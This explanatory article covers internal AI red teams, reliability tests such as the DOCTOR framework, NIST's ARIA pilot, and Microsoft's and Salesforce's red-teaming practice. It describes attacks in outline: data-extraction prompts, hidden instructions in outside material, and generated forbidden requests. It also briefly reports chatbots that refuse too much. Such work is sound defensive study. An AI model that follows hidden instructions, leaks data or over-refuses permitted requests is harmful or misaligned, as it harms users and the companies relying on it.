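# Internal red teams and published company reliability standards for AI language systems

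## What internal red teams and company standards are for

An internal red team is a group of employees who attack or stress-test their own company's systems to find failures. Companies have long kept such teams for computer security. Those that sell products based on AI language models now use them to test the models and products too, as Microsoft does with its AI Red Team. Some of these companies also have a company standard for AI, a written set of requirements that applies to all their AI products or to a stated class of them. *Reliability Testing for Natural Language Processing Systems* (Tan, Joty and colleagues, 2021) proposed that the red team maintain tests that hold every product to the standard, and that the company publish the standard to earn its users' trust.

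The products in question are NLP systems, where NLP stands for natural language processing. An NLP system is a complete product or pipeline that takes in human language and returns a label, a text or an action. A spam filter is one and a chatbot is another. The language model inside a chatbot is only a part of it. Around the model there are usually standing instructions from the company (the system prompt), filters on what goes in and what comes out, and often a database where the system looks up answers. This is the anatomy in IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. (LLM is short for large language model.)

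Suppose a phone company runs a customer-service chatbot, and three things go wrong in its first month. The chatbot insults a customer who complained about a bill. This is a safety failure, meaning that the system behaves harmfully towards users or others, whether or not anyone attacked it. Another customer sends a cleverly worded request and gets back a stranger's address and call records. This is a security failure, a weakness that lets someone gain data, access or control they should not have. A third customer disputes a charge in a regional dialect, and the chatbot treats the message as a cancellation.

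Misreading the dialect is a failure of reliability, which Tan and colleagues, following the engineering body IEEE, define as the degree to which a system performs its specified functions under specified conditions for a specified time. They prefer the word to "robustness" because researchers tend to call unfamiliar input "noisy". That label is wrong for a dialect, because the people who speak it are customers the chatbot is supposed to serve.

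An average can easily hide such a failure. If 5 percent of messages are in the dialect and the chatbot misreads half of them but gets 95 percent of all other messages right, its overall accuracy is still about 93 percent. A company standard can guard against this with a separate requirement, for example that accuracy in any dialect customers use be at most five percentage points below accuracy in the standard language. It might also forbid replies that contain another customer's data.

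### From war games to language models

The name "red team" comes from war games. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted Kriegsspiel, a tabletop simulation in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*). During the Cold War the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency applied the idea to computer security in the 1980s, using teams of independent evaluators who imitated attackers on classified systems and reported the weaknesses they found. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Defense Department set up formal red teams to challenge planners' assumptions as well as play the enemy.

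*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report on how attackers might exploit AI, suggested that red teaming would be useful for AI technologies generally. It left open what skills the work takes and how to get organisations to act on the lessons. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) went further in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, recommending that AI developers run red team exercises on their systems and share best practices and tools. They defined a red team exercise as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in a plan, organisation or technical system, often by a dedicated team that adopts an attacker's mindset and methods. They reasoned that developers often fail to anticipate the risks of what they build, and that people who did not build a system may find it easier to think like an attacker. They also warned that few AI developers had expertise in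 areas such as threat modelling, the practice of working out who might attack a system and how.

AI red teaming became widely known after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red teaming exercise, and in October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that gave red teaming a place in federal oversight of AI. According to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024), the term often concerns the security of the underlying model but increasingly also covers deliberately provoking the model into undesired or incorrect responses.

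IMDA separates content red teaming, which tests what an application writes, from cybersecurity red teaming, which covers the whole technical stack. The phone company needs both. Testers can find the insult by chatting, but the leak might come from the model or just as easily from a database that returns records without checking who is asking, and a team that only types prompts may never learn which. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI red teams test more thoroughly when they also consider a system's non-AI components. Majumdar and colleagues go further and criticize current practice for concentrating on flaws in models and neglecting how models, users and surroundings interact.

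There are signs of a shift towards whole products. The first IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026)|

 records is a change of target: in late 2024 the participants tested bare language models for harmful stereotypes, and in the latest round over 80 people from 14 Asian countries tested applications for data leakage.

### Benchmarks, field tests and audits

In a benchmark, testers put a fixed set of questions to the system, compare the replies with reference answers or criteria, and compute a score. Because the questions stay the same, the phone company can compare this month's chatbot with last month's. A benchmark that contained the same requests in the standard language and in dialect would expose the misreading quickly, but somebody has to think of including them beforehand.

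Rare failures are also hard to catch this way. If a failure occurs in a fraction p of conversations, then n independent test prompts catch at least one case with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure in one conversation out of 10,000, IMDA suggests that roughly 10,000 prompts give 99.99 percent confidence of detecting it. By the formula, 10,000 prompts give only about 63 percent, and reaching 99.99 percent takes about 92,000. A chatbot with a million conversations a month would produce about 100 such failures in that time.

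Red teamers read a reply, guess where the system is weak and adjust their next message, sometimes over many turns. This is how they find failures that nobody had listed in advance. Because they don't sample at random, their results can't be converted into a failure rate. Thirty successful attacks show that thirty routes to failure exist, but they are little evidence of how many customers will stumble on one.

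What red teamers find also depends on which failures they look for. When the testing firm Prism Eval attacked AskMax, the customer-service chatbot of Singapore's Changi Airport, it used software that wrote and refined hostile prompts in six priority categories, including misinformation, hate and illegal activities. Those categories would cover the phone company's insult, but none of them is aimed at leaked customer records or misread dialects.

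In a field test, ordinary people use the system for ordinary purposes. According to NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, field tests can reveal what content people see, and whether, how often and for whom an interaction helps or harms. A field test with dialect speakers would show whether they give up on the chatbot. It would probably miss the leak, since few ordinary customers try to extract a stranger's records.

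Brundage and colleagues define auditing as a structured process that assesses whether an organisation's present or past behaviour is consistent with principles, regulations or norms. An auditor would check whether the phone company ran the dialect test that its standard requires, and what it did about a bad result. Such an audit can expose a skipped test, but it is little help with failures that the standard's requirements don't cover.

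### The NIST pilot

NIST tried model testing, red teaming and field testing side by side in a pilot of its ARIA programme, described in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, November 2025). Five organisations submitted seven applications for three tasks: discussing a television series without spoilers, planning meals and planning travel. The tasks stood in for more serious matters. A spoiler, for instance, represented private or dangerous information.

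Model testing used a short script of fixed prompts, in effect a small benchmark. Red teamers had instructions to break each application's guardrails, the rules on what it may reveal and must not withhold. Field testers tried to plan a meal or a trip with the application. Experts then labelled the conversations, and the human testers filled in questionnaires.

Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, converted the answers for three of the applications into risk scores from 0 to 10, where higher is worse. They drew on 19 field testers, 51 red teamers and expert labels for 196 sessions.

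| Application and task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B, television without spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

A different method produced the worst score each time. Testers would have thought the travel planner nearly risk-free if they had run only the scripted prompts, and they would have missed the meal planner's problems if they had run only the field test.

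However, the scores have no estimate of uncertainty, and NIST cautions against comparing the applications with one another. The script for the meal planner had only eight prompts, all about hamburgers and hot dogs or their ingredients. Greenberg and colleagues offer several explanations for the meal planner's odd pattern of results: users may have missed faults that the experts spotted, the application may handle scripted prompts poorly, or the script may not resemble real meal planning. The pilot is much stronger evidence for using several methods together than for any particular score.

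ARIA is not a certification programme, as GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* notes, so no application passed or failed. In September 2026 NIST published a manual for planning evaluations of this kind.

### Access and independence

The phone company's own red team can read the system prompt, switch off a filter to see what changes, and try a version before launch. An outsider often has only the chat window. Inside access matters because an application can have a fault and still answer correctly. IMDA gives the example of one that does so even though its search step fetched irrelevant documents. Brundage and colleagues add that in-house expertise is valuable to organisations that can afford it, because AI systems vary widely in their properties and risks.

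Employees who did not build the chatbot can be independent of its developers but not of the company, which pays them, sets their scope and decides what to do about an unwelcome finding just before launch. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers by default have an incentive to report mainly good news, which is partly why they recommend research into third-party auditing.

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in or close to red teaming in China and found that organisational resistance and inertia made the work less effective. Seventeen interviews can't establish how common this is, and more than half of the participants had been red teaming for less than a year. Still, no amount of technical access removes the pressures they describe. Drawing on earlier research, Ren and colleagues also point out that companies have strong reasons to keep damaging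 results to themselves.

Testers described as "independent" can be employees of the organization whose product they are testing. NORC's *THIA Red-Teaming Summary* (2026) says "independent evaluators" red-teamed NORC's AI assistant for people who care for older adults, then lists the testers as five internal NORC staff. They may well have brought varied views to the job.

### Trust, trustworthiness and three claims

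Trust is a user's willingness to rely on a system, while trustworthiness is whether the system deserves that trust. The phone company's customers may trust a chatbot that leaks their data because they have never seen the leak, and they may distrust a reliable one after a single clumsy reply.

The ARIA pilot shows roughly how far users' and experts' judgments can differ. Field testers' opinions produced lower risk scores than the experts' labels for the field tests on the travel planner (1.67 against 3.06) and the meal planner (2.03 against 3.56), but a higher score on the television application (5.00 against 3.58). The user scores reflect matters such as helpfulness, accuracy and satisfaction. NIST (2025) also asked field testers whether they trusted the application and could rely on it, but did not include those answers in the scores. The comparison is therefore only indirect evidence about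 trust, but it suggests that user satisfaction is a poor gauge of whether a system is trustworthy.

Brundage and colleagues use "trust" more narrowly, to mean evidence-based confidence in a developer's claims. In their view, knowing that a laboratory has a red team can make its safety and security claims more trustworthy, but only to the extent that effective methods exist and the laboratory demonstrably uses them.

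The proposal to combine red teams with published standards depends on three claims:

- Internal red teams find the failures that matter, meaning those that would do real harm to users, and find them in time for the company to act.
- A shared standard secures compliance across products. IMDA holds that no universal baseline can suit every application, since a medical diagnosis tool needs a level of accuracy that a general enquiry service does not, so a company has to write requirements that are common to its products and still fit each one.
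- Publishing the standard builds trust. Tan and colleagues attach a condition to this, which is that the company must also ensure its products meet the standard. If it doesn't, publication may persuade people to rely on products that have not earned it.

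## The 2021 proposal: reliability tests maintained by a red team

The 2021 proposal grew out of the adversarial attack, a technique in which a researcher makes small changes to an input until a model gets it wrong. For example, a researcher might replace words in a spam message with synonyms until the filter lets it through. Researchers judged early attacks only by whether the model's accuracy fell. Tan and colleagues wanted to use the same kind of search to measure how badly a system performs when ordinary people write in ways its developers didn't plan for.

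Attacks often change several things about a sentence at once, which can produce text that nobody would write. Tan and colleagues therefore restrict the changes to one *dimension*, their term for a way that language varies in the real world. Examples include alternative spelling, grammar, dialect words ("fries" or "chips") and the mixing of two languages in one sentence. Their appendix lists several dozen dimensions, some tied to sensitive attributes such as gender or religion. Keeping to one dimension also makes a failure easier to diagnose, because engineers know which kind of change lowered the score.

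The result is a reliability test, a repeatable test of performance when the input varies in one defined way. An average-case test estimates how well the system does across the variants of an input, while a worst-case test looks for the variant it handles worst. Tan and colleagues argue that existing methods mostly overestimated worst-case performance because people wrote the test examples by hand, and with large models they can't reliably guess which examples will cause trouble. Handmade tests are also expensive. The paper cites $60,000 for one set of 96,000 questions and answers.

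### The six steps of DOCTOR

Tan and colleagues call their framework DOCTOR, after the first letters of its six steps:

1. **Define reliability requirements.** Experts and representatives of the people affected choose the dimensions, a measure of performance and a passing threshold for each dimension.
2. **Operationalize dimensions as distributions.** Engineers turn each dimension into something from which they can draw examples. "Gender" is too vague for this, but a program can swap gender pronouns.
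3. **Construct tests.** These can use collected texts, fixed rules for altering a sentence, or another model that rewrites it.
4. **Test the system and report results.**
5. **Observe the deployed system's behaviour.** A large company might convene community juries, in which people whom the system affects describe their problems with it. A small one might put up an online form.
6. **Refine the requirements and tests.**

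Most of the hard judgments come in step 1. The paper illustrates them with software that marks the essays of students in Singapore, many of whom don't speak English at home. In a history exam, a misspelled ordinary word or a sentence structure from the student's first language shouldn't change the mark. In a grammar exam, grammatical errors should affect the mark, but spelling still shouldn't. So no single list of dimensions suits all essay-marking software, let alone all of a company's products. Somebody also has to decide which dimensions matter most when there isn't time to test them all, which Tan and colleagues call "a question of values and power".

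The second illustration is a filter for violent posts on American social media. Researchers had already found that such filters flag posts in African American English as toxic more often than others, so dialect should not affect the result. However, the filter should leave a post containing a slur alone if the writer belongs to the group the slur targets and has reclaimed the word, but flag the same word from an outsider. Testing this requires information about the writer that the post may not contain.

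Both illustrations are hypothetical, and neither goes beyond step 1. The paper reports no results from running DOCTOR on a real product or across a company.

### How a test produces a score

Suppose a test has n items, such as n student answers. For each item i, the tester writes down the desired output yᵢ′. This is the original label if the variation should make no difference, and another label if it should. The tester then draws a set Cᵢ of variants along the chosen dimension, runs the system M on each variant c, and compares the output with yᵢ′ using a scoring function S. The two results are:

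- Average case: A = (1/n) Σᵢ [mean of S(yᵢ′, M(c)) over all c in Cᵢ]
- Worst case: W = (1/n) Σᵢ [minimum of S(yᵢ′, M(c)) over all c in Cᵢ]

W is the mean of each item's lowest score, and some individual answers will score below it. The test also returns the variants (in the worst-case form, only the worst one for each item) so that engineers can inspect them. These tests need only the system's inputs and outputs, so people outside the development team can write them.

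For the worst case, Tan and colleagues recommend expressing the threshold as a relative difference between the two results. One natural way to calculate this difference is δ = (A − W) / A. The system passes if δ is no larger than the threshold.

In an invented example, an essay scorer marks three answers, each in four spelling variants, and the testers measure how closely its marks agree with a human marker's on a scale from 0 to 1.

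| Answer | Standard spelling | One typing slip | Several slips | Phonetic spelling | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| All three | | | | | **0.80** | **0.65** |

The average case is 0.80 and the worst case 0.65, so the relative drop is 0.15 / 0.80, or 18.75 percent. If the threshold is 15 percent, the scorer fails.

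The scorer passes if the threshold is 20 percent. It also passes if whoever wrote the standard meant 15 percentage points, because the absolute drop is exactly 0.15. If the testers leave out phonetic spelling, perhaps because they consider it unrealistic, the average rises to 0.85, the worst case rises to 0.78, and the drop shrinks to about 8 percent. The scorer then passes comfortably, but students who spell phonetically, some of whom will be dyslexic, lose out.

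Adding difficult variants can have the same effect. Suppose the testers add two more phonetic spellings of each answer, and the scorer does as badly on them as on the first. The worst case stays at 0.65, but the average falls to 0.75 and the relative drop to 13.3 percent. The scorer passes because the test has become harder. A scorer that agrees with the human marker at 0.50 on every variant has a relative drop of zero. A company that used relative drops would therefore also need a minimum score, and its standard would have to name the variants as well as the threshold.

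*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) measured how often Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, stated its confidence in a form that software could read, with a passing mark of 80 percent. On a set of film-review questions, the model did so 94 to 99 percent of the time under three kinds of prompt variation, but only 0.2 percent of the time under the fourth, a simple paraphrase. Testers who had tried only one of the other three would have passed the model.

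### Three owners for three sets of tests

Tan and colleagues propose separate tests at three levels. The development team would write tests for its own product and run them throughout development, mainly to find and fix weaknesses. The company would have a second set for all its products, and regulators or industry bodies would have a third for certification and outside audits. The industry tests would be the most general and the least comprehensive, like the minimum safety standard for household appliances. Risky uses such as healthcare would face stricter tests. A company might go beyond the industry minimum to protect its brand.

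At the company level, either the compliance staff or the red team writes the standard. The red team, which Tan and colleagues envision as a specialized group of NLP experts, builds and maintains the tests. The company runs these tests during regular internal audits, after incidents and before major releases, especially a product's first release or a big update. It may also run them on randomly chosen live systems, with an alert for any failure.

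The company then publishes the standard so that the public can scrutinize it. Once a product has passed, its average-case and worst-case scores on every dimension can go into its model card, a public document describing its intended use, limits and test results. This would give a buyer much more information than a statement of principles. But only products that pass reach this stage, so the public wouldn't learn how many fail or how badly. Tan and colleagues assert that this openness would build users' trust but offer no evidence.

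A red team that writes both the standard and the tests can leave out a dimension because it's hard to test, and nobody else is in a position to notice. If compliance staff write the standard, they may ask for things that no one knows how to measure. Tan and colleagues address this second problem by having experts check that each dimension is testable before it goes into the requirements.

The 2021 proposal also calls for regulators to keep their tests separate and hidden from developers. One reason is that outsiders won't trust the results if developers could have seen the questions. The other is overfitting, where a system does well on the examples in a test without getting better at the task. An engineer who has seen 300 misspelled answers can train the scorer on them without improving how it handles other misspelled answers.

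The same reasoning applies inside a company, and it doesn't conflict with publishing the standard. The phone company could announce that accuracy may fall by at most 15 percent in any dialect its customers use, and keep the test messages secret. But engineers need to see an example of a failure to do much about it, and the next version of the product may have memorized any example the red team shares. The team would therefore need new variants for every major release, which makes maintaining the tests a permanent and fairly expensive job.

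### Why a pass is no guarantee

Tan and colleagues write that, if testers confine the changes to one dimension, the score on the worst variants is "a valid lower bound performance for that dimension". This is too strong. Testers try only a sample of the possible variants, so the lowest score they find can't be lower than the true minimum but can easily be higher, which makes the result too optimistic. Tan and colleagues make the same complaint about handmade tests. Their own method should come closer to the true minimum because a program can try many more variants, but any error will still be on the optimistic side.

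More recent experiments suggest the gap matters. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), researchers asked models benchmark questions in the original wording and in up to five paraphrases. On every benchmark, the number of distinct answers grew as they added paraphrases. A team that stopped after two paraphrases would have missed some of the disagreement, and there's no reason to think five is enough to find it all.

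The basic argument for testing worst-case performance has held up well. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compares a model's accuracy on single questions with its accuracy when it must get every paraphrase of a question right. The second figure is lower. The gap tends to be smaller for stronger models, but some of it remains even for the most accurate ones. Average accuracy over the paraphrases stays close to the ordinary score, so an average-case test alone would have led a tester to conclude that wording hardly matters.

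A system that passes a long series of tests may still fail occasionally. Suppose the red team draws 300 student answers at random and the scorer marks all of them acceptably. If its true failure rate were 1 percent, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent. At 95 percent confidence, the team can therefore rule out failure rates above roughly 1 percent, but not lower ones. Statisticians call this the rule of three, which says that after n independent trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. (Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.) To lower the limit to 0.1 percent, the team would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

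The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and reliability tests tend to violate both assumptions. Seventy-five answers in four spellings each make 300 trials, but a scorer that handles one spelling of an answer will probably handle another, so these trials provide less information than 300 separate answers would. A worst-case test, like red teaming, doesn't sample at random. As Tan and colleagues point out, it requires knowing only which variants are possible, not how common they are.

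Tan and colleagues doubt that current methods can guarantee that every sentence a program generates to represent African American English really belongs to that dialect. They suggest research into better generators or the use of human feedback. If the generated sentences are a caricature, the system may fail on text that no one writes, and the company will spend money fixing those failures. If they are too close to standard English, the system will pass and dialect speakers will have the same trouble as before. Having speakers of the dialect check a sample of the sentences seems like the obvious precaution, and it's cheap compared with the rest of the scheme.

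### Open-ended chatbots

The paper covers complete NLP systems but excludes bare language models, on the ground that nobody had a clear way to evaluate their performance. A language model can write a poem or a contract, so it has no single function against which to measure reliability. The restriction was sensible in 2021, and it still allows for a customer-service chatbot, which has a defined job. But a chatbot is also hard to evaluate, though less so than a bare language model. A tester can compare an essay-scoring system's mark with a human's, but when a customer disputes a charge, dozens of replies would be acceptable, so there is no single desired output y′. Tan and colleagues leave the choice of measure to other research.

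Since then, researchers and companies have mostly switched from comparing a reply with a desired output to having a second language model judge whether the reply follows a written rule. Microsoft released a tool of this kind, ASSERT, on 2 June 2026, according to Microsoft's *Build agents you can trust across any framework with open evals* (2026). A developer gives it a description of how a system should behave, for example that a support agent should issue refunds below a certain amount, pass likely fraud to a human and decline requests that the policy doesn't allow.

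Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT* describes four stages. The tool first expands the description into a detailed list of permissible and impermissible behaviours, which developers and policy experts can edit. It then generates test conversations, some harmless and some hostile, across conditions the developer chooses, such as the type of task or user. Next it runs them and records what the system does along the way, including any outside tools it uses. Finally, a judge model labels each run, with a reason and a citation of the rule it applied.

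In Microsoft's example, a travel planner goes through five scenarios. It refuses too much in 40 percent of them and violates its policy in 60 percent. A single overall score would have hidden that these are opposite faults. Five scenarios are so few that even five clean runs would have left a failure rate of 45 percent possible at 95 percent confidence.

Microsoft also compared ASSERT with an in-house method that generated tests more directly from the same descriptions. Across five behaviours and three models, ASSERT covered about 1.2 times as much of the intended behaviour and found about 1.5 times as many cases worth inspecting. Its judges typically agreed with human reviewers 80 to 90 percent of the time, and the reviewers agreed with one another about 90 percent of the time.

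That may be good enough for an average score, but it could make a worst-case test unreliable. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 10 percent of acceptable replies, independently of one another, and a faultless chatbot answers four variants of every question. Its average-case score will be 0.90. Its worst-case score will be the chance that all four replies to a question avoid a false flag, which is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The relative drop is 27 percent, so the chatbot fails the 15 percent threshold solely because of the judge's errors. Microsoft's figures don't show how many of the disagreements are false flags, but any company that combines worst-case scores with model judges would have to find out, and probably have people check the flagged replies.

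Random variation in the chatbot's replies causes a similar problem. *AdaT$^2$* (2026), which presents a method for testing conversational agents, cites benchmarks on which agents behave inconsistently when testers repeat the same trial. The lowest of four scores may therefore reflect chance rather than spelling or dialect. Testers can deal with this by running each variant several times and averaging the scores before finding the lowest, but this requires several times as much testing.

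The tests may also not check the company's own rules. *AdaT$^2$* examines AgentEval, an earlier tool that writes tests from records of an agent's conversations, and reports that 22 to 36 percent of its tests require behaviour that follows only from the underlying model's knowledge of the field. An agent could fail such a test without breaking any company rule. *AgenTest* (2026) likewise infers some of its business rules from general knowledge of the field, and leaves better validation of those rules to future work. This matters for a company standard because a product team that fails a test will want to know which requirement it has broken.

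Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Shield*, tie every test to a written clause. Their tool, POLARIS, splits a policy into single prohibitions, so that "Do not distribute drugs or firearms" becomes two rules. It translates each rule into a logical formula ("if these conditions hold, rule R is violated") and links the people, objects and actions in all the rules into one graph. A random path through the graph gives the outline of a forbidden request, such as one from a user who poses as a screenwriter while researching a cyberattack, and a language model turns the outline into a natural question. Lu and colleagues applied POLARIS to 16 policies from nine AI companies and to prohibitions from four Chinese regulatory documents.

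This makes it possible to measure what share of a standard's clauses the tests reach, which most red teaming can't do. The measure is lenient, though, because a clause counts as covered once the tool has produced a single question that violates it. Lu and colleagues also measure how much of existing safety benchmarks their questions cover, but the result depends heavily on how similar two questions must be to count as a match. For HarmBench, a widely used benchmark, coverage is 45 percent under their strictest setting and 93 percent under their loosest. They tried the questions on six small, older models and deliberately counted failures instead of estimating a failure rate. POLARIS is a promising way to write tests, but the experiments provide little evidence of how well a current product complies.

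This work makes the 2021 method usable for chatbots with a defined job and clear written rules, but it helps much less when requirements are vague. Microsoft warns that vague specifications produce vague scenarios, that artificial conversations can miss failures that appear only in real use, and that nobody should treat such an evaluation as a compliance certification. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) presents ASSERT chiefly as a tool for customers to turn their own policies into repeatable tests, which is a separate task from holding Microsoft's own products to its own standard.

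RAMPART, another Microsoft tool, is closer to what Tan and colleagues wanted from a red team. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) explains that engineers can use it to turn red-team findings and incidents into lasting tests that run automatically as developers change the code. If the phone company's red team got a stranger's call records out of the chatbot, the tests would repeat the same trick on every later version. Such tests catch old failures that return but are not much use for finding new ones, so a red team that maintains them still needs time to look for new failures. One of the main lessons in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), also from Microsoft, is that "AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking".

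### What Salesforce built

Four of the paper's six authors (Tan, Joty, Baxter and Bennett) worked at Salesforce Research, part of a company that sells customer relationship software. Salesforce has since built a central review process and its own red-teaming software. Both resemble the company level of the 2021 proposal in several ways, though the red-teaming software has a different origin.

According to Salesforce's *Trusted AI and Agents Impact Report* (2025), every review starts with a form on which product teams answer questions about what they are building. The company's Office of Ethical and Humane Use scores the answers to identify risky products. Its staff assess each risk with and without safeguards, and if there is doubt about whether the safeguards work, a testing team checks them. Staff file ethical problems as bugs in the same system that engineers use for other faults, each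 with a severity score and a deadline. An unresolved bug can block or delay a launch, which gives the tests some force. Tan and colleagues say little about enforcement; they specify when a company should run its tests but not who can stop a release.

Salesforce wrote an internal library for automated testing called fuzzai. The name comes from fuzzing, an old security technique in which a tool feeds a program large numbers of altered inputs to find bugs. According to Salesforce's *Automating the Adversary*, components called mutators rewrite a prompt while keeping its meaning, and judges classify the replies, much like the 2021 algorithm draws variants and scores them. But the article traces the idea to a fuzzing specialist on the security team and to a paper on a similar tool, FuzzLLM, and doesn't mention DOCTOR. Fuzzai's mutators also produce hostile prompts as well as ordinary linguistic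 variety, mixing purposes that Tan and colleagues wanted to keep separate.

Salesforce had practical problems with artificial examples. Its mutators, which rewrite prompts to expand the test data, sometimes refuse to rewrite a prompt or carry out the request in it instead, so the company added judges to check their output. Even so, Salesforce credits the method with nearly 60 findings across eight of its technologies, all of which went to the product teams.

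Red teams also test for ordinary mistakes. Salesforce's *AI Red Teaming* describes what is in effect a spelling test, in which a user asks about "Acme Kinc" instead of "Acme Inc." and gets a problematic answer. According to Salesforce's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the company had carried out 19 internal and two external red-teaming exercises by September 2024. The same report states that work with a partner cut biased outputs in generated content from 69 to 4 percent. It doesn't give the number of prompts behind those percentages, so a reader can't work out how uncertain the 4 percent figure is.

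Salesforce favors sharing tests within a company over hiding them. In a 2024 post about reproducible red teaming, it advises companies to let many teams read the test data but only a few edit it, so that others can repeat a test. Its testing team also designs tests with the product team. Both practices probably make failures easier to fix, but they also make overfitting more likely. In its G7 filing, Salesforce warns of this problem with public benchmarks, where some models may score especially well because they trained on the test questions.

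The biggest difference from the 2021 proposal is in what the public can see. The 2025 report's account of the review process refers to "defined thresholds" without giving their values. Salesforce's *How we build trusted AI* offers public model cards with evaluation highlights, but these cover the models that Salesforce owns, whereas Tan and colleagues wanted results for complete systems. In its 2026 financial year, Salesforce reviewed more than 240 customer-facing AI capabilities and more than 370 internal uses before deployment, according to *Trust in the Era of Agents*, a summary of the company's second annual report. The summary doesn't give the number that failed a test or the score needed to pass.

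## Microsoft's AI Red Team and what it finds in products

Microsoft founded its AI Red Team in 2018, three years before Tan and colleagues proposed that such teams maintain a company's reliability tests. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, the team's white paper of January 2025, it grew out of earlier red-team work at the company and began with ordinary security flaws and ways to fool older kinds of machine-learning model. Its job widened after Microsoft released Bing Chat in February 2023 and began connecting language models to databases, software tools and outside sources. A product like that can leak data, but it can also give dangerous advice or demean the person using it. In a Microsoft feature on the team's work, its leader, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, calls security, responsible AI and AI safety "different facets of the same coin". (Responsible AI is Microsoft's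 umbrella term for avoiding harms such as hate speech and bias.)

### Choosing targets and reporting flaws

The team works independently of the product groups. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* says that the team tests the company's highest-risk systems and models before release, and that product teams also test their own work with tools and guidance from expert red teamers. In 2024 the central team tested every flagship model that Microsoft added to Azure OpenAI Service, which gives customers access to OpenAI's models, and every release in Phi, Microsoft's own family of small models.

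A central team can't test every product, so it makes sense to start with the riskiest ones. But someone has to judge the risk before testing starts, and some risks are less obvious than those of a medical chatbot. An assistant that drafts meeting notes may not look risky, and if it turns out to have access to confidential files, the only people who tested it may be the ones who built it.

Once it has a target, the team identifies the harms the system could cause, based on what it can do and where people will use it, then works backwards to how someone might cause them. The same language model might help one customer write fiction and summarize patient records for another, and an invented detail matters far more in the records. A team that started from a list of known attacks could easily spend its time on ones that do little damage in the product it is testing.

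The red team only identifies risks, and the product teams are responsible for fixing them. Microsoft's 2026 transparency report illustrates this with a case study of Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and schedules meetings for its user. The red team helped to identify the main risks, including inaccurate work and instructions hidden in outside material. The developers then ran the evaluations and added safeguards, such as having the agent ask for approval before it sends or changes anything the user hasn't already authorized. Microsoft reports that the evaluations showed "a higher degree of resistance" to these risks, but the case study doesn't include the scores or the baseline for comparison.

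Under this arrangement, engineers who know the code make the repairs, so the red team does not evaluate its own fixes. The red team also has a narrower role than Tan and colleagues had in mind, because a separate release review decides whether a product meets the company standard and treats a red-team finding as only one piece of evidence.

### How the team records a finding

The team describes each finding under five headings. The system is the model or product under test, and the actor is the person the tester imitates. The techniques are what the actor does, and the team matches them where possible to public catalogues of attacks from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. The weakness is the flaw that makes the failure possible, and the impact is the harm that follows.

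The actor need not be hostile. Testers also imitate ordinary users who run into trouble by accident, so the same scheme works for safety and security failures. Two of the five case studies in the white paper show how different the entries can be:

| | A user in distress | An outdated video component |
|---|---|---|
| System | A chatbot built on a language model | An AI application that processes videos |
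| Actor | A distressed person with no hostile intent | A hostile user |
| Techniques | Ordinary conversation over several turns | Probing the service and submitting a malicious file |
| Weakness | Inadequate safety training | Old software with a well-known flaw |
| Impact | Possible harm to the user's mental health | Access to internal resources and higher system privileges |

In the distress case, testers played people who were, for instance, grieving, looking for mental health advice or thinking of harming themselves. A good reply is hard to define in advance. A chatbot that recites a helpline number and ends the conversation may follow its rules and still leave a lonely person feeling worse. The team was therefore developing guidelines for these tests with Microsoft Research and specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine.

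The video application had a security flaw unrelated to the language model. It used an old version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling audio and video, that could have let a hostile user make Microsoft's servers reach internal resources closed to outsiders. The product team installed a secure version and isolated the component.

The repair of the video application is also much easier to check. Testers can repeat the attack to see that it no longer works, and they can look for outdated components before every later release. A single conversation can't show that a chatbot now treats distressed people well, because both the chatbot's replies and the people vary. The published case is a useful example of something to test for, but it doesn't name the chatbot or report how often it replied badly, so prospective users can learn almost nothing from it about a particular product.

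### How the counts fit together

Between 2021 and October 2024 the team carried out more than 80 operations on more than 100 products. SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* reports that 45 percent of the targets were apps and features, 24 percent models, 16 percent plugins and 15 percent copilots, Microsoft's name for its AI assistants. About three-quarters were therefore products or parts of products rather than bare models. That counts in Microsoft's favour, given Majumdar and colleagues' complaint that red teams concentrate on models.

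Microsoft counted 67 operations in 2024. In its 2026 report, it counted more than 100 in 2025 and described this as 1.5 times the previous year's testing, which is consistent with the 2024 count (1.5 × 67 = 100.5).

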